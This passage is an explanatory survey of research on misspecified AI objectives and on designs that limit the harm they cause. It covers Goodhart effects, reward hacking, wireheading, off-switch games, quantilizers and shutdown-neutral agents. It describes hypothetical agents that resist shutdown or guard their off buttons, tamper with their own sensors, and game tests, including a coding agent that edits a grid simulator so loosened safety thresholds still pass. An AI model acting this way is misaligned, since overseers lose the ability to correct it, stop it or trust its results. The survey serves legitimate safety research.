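If the company starts with 10 hours of deliveries, each hour the program moves from checks to deliveries raises both the proxy and the true utility until the split is even. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true utility falls, and the fall has no limit as b, the hours spent on checks, approaches zero. Moving half an hour from checks to deliveries lowers the true utility by only 0.0001 at 50/50, but by 0.69 at 99/1.

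*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose proxy utility function covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People want more of every attribute, but a constraint, such as limited time or money, stops all of them from rising together. The paper's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

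That may not be a disaster. If the company's true utility were √a + √b, cutting safety checks to zero would reduce it only from 14.1 to 10. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually takes true utility below any chosen level, however the agent searches. First, the possible states that reach the chosen level must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the minimum value of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

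The planning example meets these conditions if we measure the attributes as ln a and ln b. Neither can exceed ln 100, about 4.6, so keeping their sum above a given level also keeps each one above some minimum. The conditions fail if the true utility is a + b, because moving an hour from one activity to the other then leaves it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for the conditions to hold. A legal minimum of five hours of checks would also limit the damage, since the program would stop at 95/5 with a true utility of 6.16, but whoever imposed the minimum would have to know that checks matter.

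They also simulate a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. True utility eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An agent that maximises the sum of two attributes sets them to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

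### How much the designers would have to specify

A natural response is to add the missing attribute. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information designers would need to supply before a very capable agent could safely maximise a fixed formula for scoring outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues start with two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a very capable agent maximising an arbitrary formula, which is likely to rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any result below it catastrophic.

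Let V be the threshold, and let w be the average true reward from the best arbitrary formula plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. To stay above the threshold on average, the formula must contain at least

(1/p) · [V · log₂(V/w) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − w))]

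bits of information about what people want. The bracket roughly measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the outcome the designers describe may turn out to be unattainable, so they need a long list of alternatives.

With V = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the formula gives a requirement of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the list might have to include millions or billions of outcomes.

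The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since telling the robot that broken parcels are bad gives it information about an enormous number of outcomes. In a second theorem, the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that designers can patch a formula one failure at a time, but it doesn't establish that a short description of human preferences is impossible.

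The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its formula penalises outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to get any of them accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The paper also proves that even a formula with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it only weakly.

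### Which proxies are safe to improve

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the long run. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether improving the proxy could lower the true reward at any stage. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

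The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rounding the true values can also produce a hackable or an unhackable proxy. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

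These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, and 0 to one that always cleans only the kitchen. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments with Markov rewards, if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same score or both rank all policies identically. The proof idea is to describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies fill a solid region, and from a point inside it the frequencies can be adjusted slightly in any direction. Unless one of these exceptions holds, some small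 adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other.

Excluding policies that have poor proxy scores or are very random doesn't help, because a solid region remains either way. Allowing only a finite list of policies does help. If at least two policies on the list have different frequencies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't just copy the true ranking. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie, since a tie doesn't count as a reversal.

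*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy corrected with human feedback is unhackable over two policies: the policy that scores highest on the corrected proxy and a reference policy. Developers can therefore trust the corrected proxy to compare those two, but the proof doesn't cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since a hackable proxy need not lead to harm. A pair counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve strange policies that no agent would find. An exact maximiser only needs a proxy that ranks the right policy first, which is a much weaker requirement than unhackability. If the cleaning robot has time for all three rooms, any positive scores will make it clean all three. Errors in the scores matter when the battery won't last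 for all three and the robot has to choose between the kitchen and the other two.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

In the planning example, the program did well until the split was even. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain geometrically why agents that learn from rewards often follow the same pattern (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They too describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its reward rises fastest.

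Suppose a robot can spend a share x of its day delivering in the north of a city and a share y in the south, with x + y at most 1. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. The robot starts idle and always changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | North (x) | South (y) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The day is full | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
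| Training ends | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, the robot has spare time, so it adds deliveries in both areas and both rewards rise. Once the day is full, it can raise the proxy reward only by taking time from the south, which lowers the true reward. In general, if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the policy reaches a side of the shape. The policy then has to move along that side, which may lower the true reward. The same can happen each time the policy reaches another side and has to change direction again.

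Karwowski and colleagues tested this with randomly generated rewards in several kinds of small environment, including grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Even when the true reward never fell, it could still end up well below its maximum, so the other 80.7% of proxies weren't necessarily good.

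The paper also derives a rule for when to stop training. Designers need an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and they stop when the proxy is rising too slowly for the size of the change in behaviour. In the city example, the angle is about 37 degrees, and the rule stops training exactly when the robot's day is full. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it is cautious and gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If designers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

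### Rare, enormous errors

Developers can also limit optimisation by keeping an agent close to a policy that people already trust. When they train language models on human ratings, they often do this by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty is based on KL divergence. To calculate it, they divide the new policy's probability of producing each output by the trusted policy's probability, take the logarithm, and average the result over the new policy's outputs.

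Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely. They write the proxy as the true utility plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows.

Suppose that under the trusted policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in every 100,000 outputs, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With sufficiently large and rare errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily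 small divergence from the trusted one. People gain nothing, because almost all of the outputs are the same as before.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the trick requires far too much divergence. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would take a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without bound if true utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit.

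Independence between the error and true utility is a strong condition. In one of the paper's examples, the error is zero for very good and very bad outputs but varies widely for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Yet nearly all the highest-scoring outputs are middling, so selecting for a very high score gives an average true utility close to zero, the same as no selection.

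Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two models trained to rate text. The scores looked light-tailed, although the sampling could have missed rare extremes. Other researchers had already found that optimising such scores too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and quality are not independent.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same two dangers by summarising results in which the effect of optimisation depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true goal's. If the goal's tail is heavier, more optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

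*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious component, and proves that training amplifies the spurious component. In one case with two possible outputs, training lowers the true acceptance rate. For instance, suppose people accept a plain answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 60% of the time, but the spurious component gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.5 and 0.75. A model that starts by giving each answer half the time has a true acceptance rate of 70%, and training pushes that rate towards 60%. None of these numbers is extreme, so capping the reward would not prevent this.

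### Scoring the sensors instead of the world

A formula can list everything people value and still refer to the wrong thing. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points whenever its camera shows an intact parcel on a doorstep. It could tape a photograph of that scene over the lens. The fast route earns 8.5 points on average, so using the photograph has a higher expected score if the robot is more than 85% sure it will work.

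*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a "delusion box", imagined by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent rewarded through its observations will use the box once it is confident that the box exists, because the box can provide a constant maximum reward and nothing outside it can provide more. An agent whose only goal is to predict its next observation would use it too, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains.

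Telling the agent that its sensors may be wrong isn't enough. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues consider a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot can't tell from the reading whether the shower is really that good or the sensor is wrong. For every world that fits its readings, there is another with the same readings but different sensor errors, in which everything good is bad. Without further assumptions, any agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half the largest possible loss.

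Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few situations corrupt the sensor and that many offer high true reward. They compare an agent that maximises its readings with one that treats the readings only as evidence of the true reward. With ten situations where the sensor might be wrong, both agents can still lose 0.9 points per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it learns about each situation only while it is there, so it has no independent check on a false reading.

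The agent can solve this by cross-checking. If at most one situation corrupts its sensors, and it can observe the shower's reward from three different places, at least two of the readings will be right, so the agent can trust the majority.

Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then assign utility to states of that model. If the delivery robot taped the photograph over its lens, its model would contain a covered camera and a parcel still in the van. The robot would gain no utility from the photograph, and the covered camera would make it harder to deliver anything.

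Hibbard proves, in a small example, that an agent able to overwrite its own observations does not do so. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches a hidden variable, which it can infer from two others that it observes. The variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would gradually lose track of the pattern, and pure guessing would score only 0.5 per step.

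This is an improvement, but Hibbard acknowledges several limits. The paper argues from two examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the world being partly random, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer needs its sensors. Finally, a utility function written in advance may match nothing in the model that the agent learns, or match the wrong thing, as with a robot that learns its own representations of parcels and doorsteps.

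The designers must also choose the right part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a utility function defined over states can still reward self-delusion, because the state of the agent's sensors is part of the state of the world. The incentive disappears if the function depends only on the part outside the sensors. (A footnote records Hibbard's view that his own functions are different in spirit.)

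A similar problem arises if the function refers to what people want. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard considers an agent that uses a model of each person to predict how satisfied that person would be with a possible future. Such an agent can score highly by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard suggests judging every future by the values people held at the start. This removes the incentive to change people, but the agent then ignores their later changes of mind unless its designers update the function.

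### What a reader of the formula can foresee

An engineer who reads the planning program's formula and knows that deliveries and safety checks share 100 hours can reliably predict, before the program runs, that checks will get no time. But the engineer can't tell from the formula alone that this allocation is a mistake, because the formula leaves out the value the company places on safety checks.

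Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that anything the formula omits will fall to its minimum if it competes for the same resources as what the formula includes and the agent settles on a final state. But the theorem doesn't show what has been omitted. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which requires a bound on how wrong the proxy is, doesn't show where the proxy is wrong either. Only someone who already knows what the formula omits can predict which of the agent's actions will be errors, and that person could usually have corrected the formula.

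But people can know something without thinking to write it down. A manager who forgot to mention safety checks may object immediately to a forecast that shows the checks falling to zero. An explicit formula makes such a forecast possible, as long as the engineer's model includes safety checks. If it doesn't, nobody will see the problem until the program is running. The mistake will then be easy to reproduce, because the program will make it every week.

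## Designs that limit the damage from a wrong utility function

Engineers who can't find every error in a utility function can still try to build an agent that does less harm when the function is wrong. One safeguard is an off switch, but a plain expected utility maximiser with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, and so to disable the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results of this kind to agents that simply maximise expected reward, in finite environments that give no reward for switching off and positive reward for some catastrophes.

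Researchers have therefore proposed agents that lack some feature of a plain maximiser. Some don't know their own utility function, some don't always pick the highest-scoring action, and some have preferences that no single utility function can represent.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is designed to satisfy one person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off.

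Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to the person is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6, because the person stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

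The general theorem covers any beliefs the robot has about the action's utility U. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring beats the robot's best alternative by the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0).

In the example these are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

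People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses correctly with probability r, deferring in the example is worth 10r − 4, which is better than acting only if r is above 0.6. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the person has to be:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who is always right | Defer to someone who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
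| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring to someone else's judgment, and loses if that judgment is fallible. Designers sometimes want a robot that doesn't defer. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

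They also derive a formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′(U) is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the robot is less certain and the person is more discerning.

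If designers try to get this benefit by making the robot doubt everything, they lose some expected utility. Suppose the robot's evidence justifies 95% confidence in an action, but they program it to be only 60% confident. It will then defer to the person who is right 80% of the time, which has a true expected utility of 7.5, although acting on its own would have yielded 9. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a stronger incentive to defer caused a larger loss of utility when the robot had more actions to choose from.

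In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend these results to a robot that learns a person's utility function from the person's choices. They prove that deferring to a person who sometimes errs is never optimal for a robot with no uncertainty. They also simulated 1,000 people with random utility functions and gave a robot 30 noisy choices from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, whereas robots that calculated their uncertainty roughly made decisions close to those of a robot that calculated it much more carefully. Deferring is also worthwhile only if interrupting the person does little harm. In the example above, the robot would stop asking if an interruption lowered the person's utility by more than 4 points.

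### When the robot's doubts miss the error

The robot's uncertainty doesn't help with errors the robot hasn't considered. Suppose a bug makes it believe that the person chooses by tossing a coin, when the person always knows best. Deferring then appears to be worth 10 · 0.5 − 4 = 1, so the robot acts, which is worth 2, even though deferring is really worth 6. A bug that makes the robot certain the action is good has a similar effect, because no instruction can change that belief.

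*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a game with such an error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows the value of the risky action and can advise the robot. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 points in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, the loss is 2.5 points per game, which is more than the robot can earn per game from the other 95%.

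Letting the person tell the robot to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects at least 2 points from continuing. Carey then tries several repairs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown instruction | Ignores the instruction | Negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
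| Forced obedience, but the robot can avoid the situation where the instruction works | Avoids that situation | Negative |
| Forced obedience, avoidance possible, large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | 0 |
| Forced obedience, avoidance possible, shutdown worth as much as the robot would expect from continuing | Shuts down if avoidance costs it a little, and avoids the instruction if avoidance gains it a little | Positive or negative |

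The robot can also misinterpret what the person does. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the person choose the good action many times, and its predictions all appear correct, so it concludes that its model is sound. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown instructions.

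Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. This goal seems right because an off switch is mainly for when something else has gone wrong. The goal is hard to achieve, though, as the table shows, because forcing the robot to respond to the switch leaves it free to avoid the switch.

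An agent that is unsure of its goal still maximises expected utility, so it is as coherent as a plain maximiser. Predicting its actions takes more information, including its prior beliefs, the evidence it has seen and its model of the person. Once it defers, an observer has to predict the person too. But deferring can make the results more predictable. In the first example, acting at once leads to +10 or −10, while deferring to a perfect judge leads to +10 or 0, so an observer can rule out the bad result without knowing what the person will decide.

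### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed leaving the utility function fixed and weakening the maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the resulting agent, a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the delivery plans that human couriers make, each weighted by how often they make it. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the couriers, and as q approaches 0 it tends towards choosing the highest-scoring plan that a courier might make.

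Let D(a) be the probability of an action under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides the probability of each action in it by q, and gives every action below it a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left.) Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

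Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds however wrong that function is, and nobody needs to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one in 10,000 couriers' plans cuts through a playground, and the robot's formula ignores children. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 0.0001 / 0.01 = 1% chance of taking the playground route. It reaches that limit if the formula ranks the playground plan in the top 1%. Over 1,000 trips, couriers would cross the playground an average of 0.1 times, and the quantilizer an average of up to 10 times. A maximiser would cross it on all 1,000 trips if that plan scored highest.

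Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy with this guarantee. If a strategy chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the couriers do, and only that action caused harm, the expected harm would exceed the bound. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore respect the same cap on each action. A quantilizer scores highest under the cap because it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

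The cap is stricter than the KL penalty that developers use on language models. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, a model could raise the frequency of a one-in-a-billion error to 1% while diverging very little from the trusted policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in ten million.

But 1% may still be far too high for a serious harm, and the risk accumulates. A quantilizer that makes a fresh choice on each of 100 trips, with a 1% risk each time, has a 63% chance of crossing the playground at least once, compared with about 1% for couriers. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound also gives no protection if the trusted distribution isn't very safe to begin with. If couriers crossed the playground in 1% of their plans, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so every time.

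The bound requires that hidden harm is never negative, so the formula may overestimate how good an action is but not underestimate it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when actions can also have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. Couriers who choose among them as usual lose nothing on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 every time. Carey proves that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

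Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, although the true goal was to keep hopping and cover distance. In all three tasks, the agents that maximised the proxy scored well on it but badly on the true goal, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs had to learn the trusted distribution from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that learning. In a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one writer still calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

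A quantilizer's next action is harder to predict than a maximiser's, because a quantilizer chooses at random. If the top 1% of the couriers' plans consists of 100 equally common ones, nobody can predict the robot's choice with more than 1% confidence. But an observer can use the couriers' record to set an upper limit on how often the robot will do any particular kind of harm. To do this for a maximiser, the observer would first have to know what its utility function leaves out.

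### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley's 2024 theorem explains why this is difficult for agents with ordinary preferences.

Suppose finishing the day's deliveries is worth 8 to a robot and stopping early is worth 5. If the robot leaves its stop button alone, someone will press it with probability 0.5, so the robot's expected utility is 6.5. Guarding the button lowers that probability to 0.1 and raises the expected utility to 7.7, so the robot guards it. If stopping early is worth 9 instead, the robot does best by pressing the button itself.

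Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem's assumptions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better lottery, and is indifferent when probability moves between lotteries it considers equally good. It plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

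Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but a single extra parcel could break the tie. Thornley therefore proposes a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, it prefers delivering ten parcels before a noon shutdown to delivering eight, but has no preference between either of these and delivering twenty before an evening shutdown. These gaps make its preferences incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

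Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds, as Thorstad describes. The agents moved between squares to collect coins, and could press a button that postponed the end of the game. The researchers' reward function discounts coins when an agent keeps choosing the same game length, so that the agent learns to vary the length at random. They measured two things:

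- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 bit, one that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0.
- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

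The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. This shows that agents can learn the behaviour in a simple environment where training directly rewards it. It is much weaker evidence about how a capable system would behave when it encounters an unfamiliar way to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the design carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button and collect two in a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both still have a usefulness of 1, because each collects all it can in the time it has. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still presses the button only half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues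 that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes him more likely to go to jail.

How much usefulness the agent loses under this design depends on what counts as the end of a trajectory. If designers count only a press of the shutdown button, the agent is indifferent to when the button is pressed, as they intended. If they also count a flat battery, the robot may not recharge itself.

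Thorstad also doubts that the theorem gives much reason to fear a catastrophe. In the theorem's basic form, nobody has yet asked the agent to shut down. A request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares at all about what people want might then prefer to stop. Designers may not be able to make an agent perfectly obedient, but it would have to care very little about people to ignore an emphatic warning that it was about to destroy them. Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár, who apply the reward-swapping argument of Turner and colleagues to trained agents. They assume that all reward functions that lead to optimal behaviour in training are equally likely to result from it. Thorstad replies that they aren't equally likely, because real systems generalise from what they have learned.

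These objections weaken the case that shutdown resistance is the default. But the first objection, like the off-switch game, requires the agent to interpret the request correctly and give it enough weight, and Carey's faulty robot does neither. Someone who wants an off switch that works on such a robot still has a reason to accept the drawbacks of a design like Thornley's.

Thornley's agent is designed so that an observer can't predict whether it will choose the long game or the short one. Once the observer knows the length, the agent is as predictable as a plain maximiser, because it collects as many coins as it can in a game of that length. The design's main advantage would be that an observer who knows nothing about the agent's task could still predict that it won't go out of its way to stay on.

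### When people can't compare the options

Benavoli and colleagues argue that robots also need to allow for gaps in human preferences. Suppose a manager who cares about speed and safety must choose between two plans. One scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, and the other scores 4 for speed and 8 for safety. The manager may reasonably give different answers on different days, depending on which quality they weigh more heavily at the time. A robot that assumes the manager has a single utility function will interpret these changes as mistakes. If it is also certain of that function, it will never defer to the manager.

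Developers often collect human ratings of language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a robot learns several utility functions instead of one, and people can decline to compare options, then no alternative is better by every measure than deferring to a rational person. However, the robot often has no best action. An observer can predict that it won't choose a plan that is both slower and less safe than another, but can't predict from its preferences how it will trade speed against safety.

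### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues also propose a different solution to the shutdown problem. They want the robot to obey whether the person says "shut down" or "stay on", and they want its preferences about tasks to be independent of those about shutdown. They prove that its utility must then be the sum of a shutdown term and a task term, and that the robot can obey both instructions only if the shutdown term depends on which one the person gives.

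A large bonus for obeying does not guarantee that the robot will obey. If obedience is worth 100 points and each parcel 10, the robot will disobey as soon as doing so lets it deliver eleven more parcels. A larger bonus only raises the number of extra parcels needed. An infinite bonus makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 10 is no better than infinity plus 6, so it can no longer choose between tasks.

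They propose a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and compares them by the value of the task only if they tie. No number of parcels can outweigh disobedience, and the robot still prefers ten parcels to eight. Its preferences are complete but, like other absolute priorities, they violate continuity.

Within this model, the robot's obedience is more predictable than a plain maximiser's, because an observer can be sure of it without knowing anything about the robot's task scores, which may be badly wrong. But the instruction is already fixed when the robot chooses. If the robot could influence whether anyone gives the instruction, obeying would satisfy its first priority either way, and it would deliver more parcels if nobody told it to stop. It would therefore still have a reason to keep people away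 from the button, as in Thornley's theorem.

Absolute priorities also work badly when there is any uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive to get a coffee, because driving always carries some risk. They think shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot disengages. They leave how to build such a system to future work.

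Even a clear instruction may not arrive. Suppose one route passes through a tunnel where the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown signal. A robot that ranks routes first by its probability of obeying must take the other route, even if every parcel arrives a day late. Two real routes would rarely have exactly the same probability, so the task scores would seldom affect the robot's choice. To predict its route, an observer would need to know about tiny differences in radio reception more than about the value of the parcels.

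## Experiments with agents given an explicit objective

Theorems about expected utility maximisers assume exact calculation. Real programs only approximate it, so researchers have run experiments to see how consistent and predictable these programs are. Chess and Go are the cleanest tests because their rules define winning exactly, so a failure can't come from a badly written goal.

An agent that used its explicit objective only in training, and doesn't use it to make each choice, may end up pursuing a different one.

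### Chess engines that value one position two ways

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. Its goal is exactly defined, but it chooses each move using learned estimates of a position's result. A neural network produces these estimates, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and a search procedure combines them for many positions that could follow.

It is hard to check whether a superhuman chess engine has valued a position correctly, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, checked whether Leela's valuations agreed with one another. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around doesn't change who should win. Swapping the two sides' colours doesn't change this either. Making a player's only legal move shouldn't change the valuation, nor should making the move the engine recommends.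 Leela ran in a deterministic mode and examined 400 positions for each valuation, so chance can't explain the differences between valuations that should have matched.

| Check | Boards tested | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
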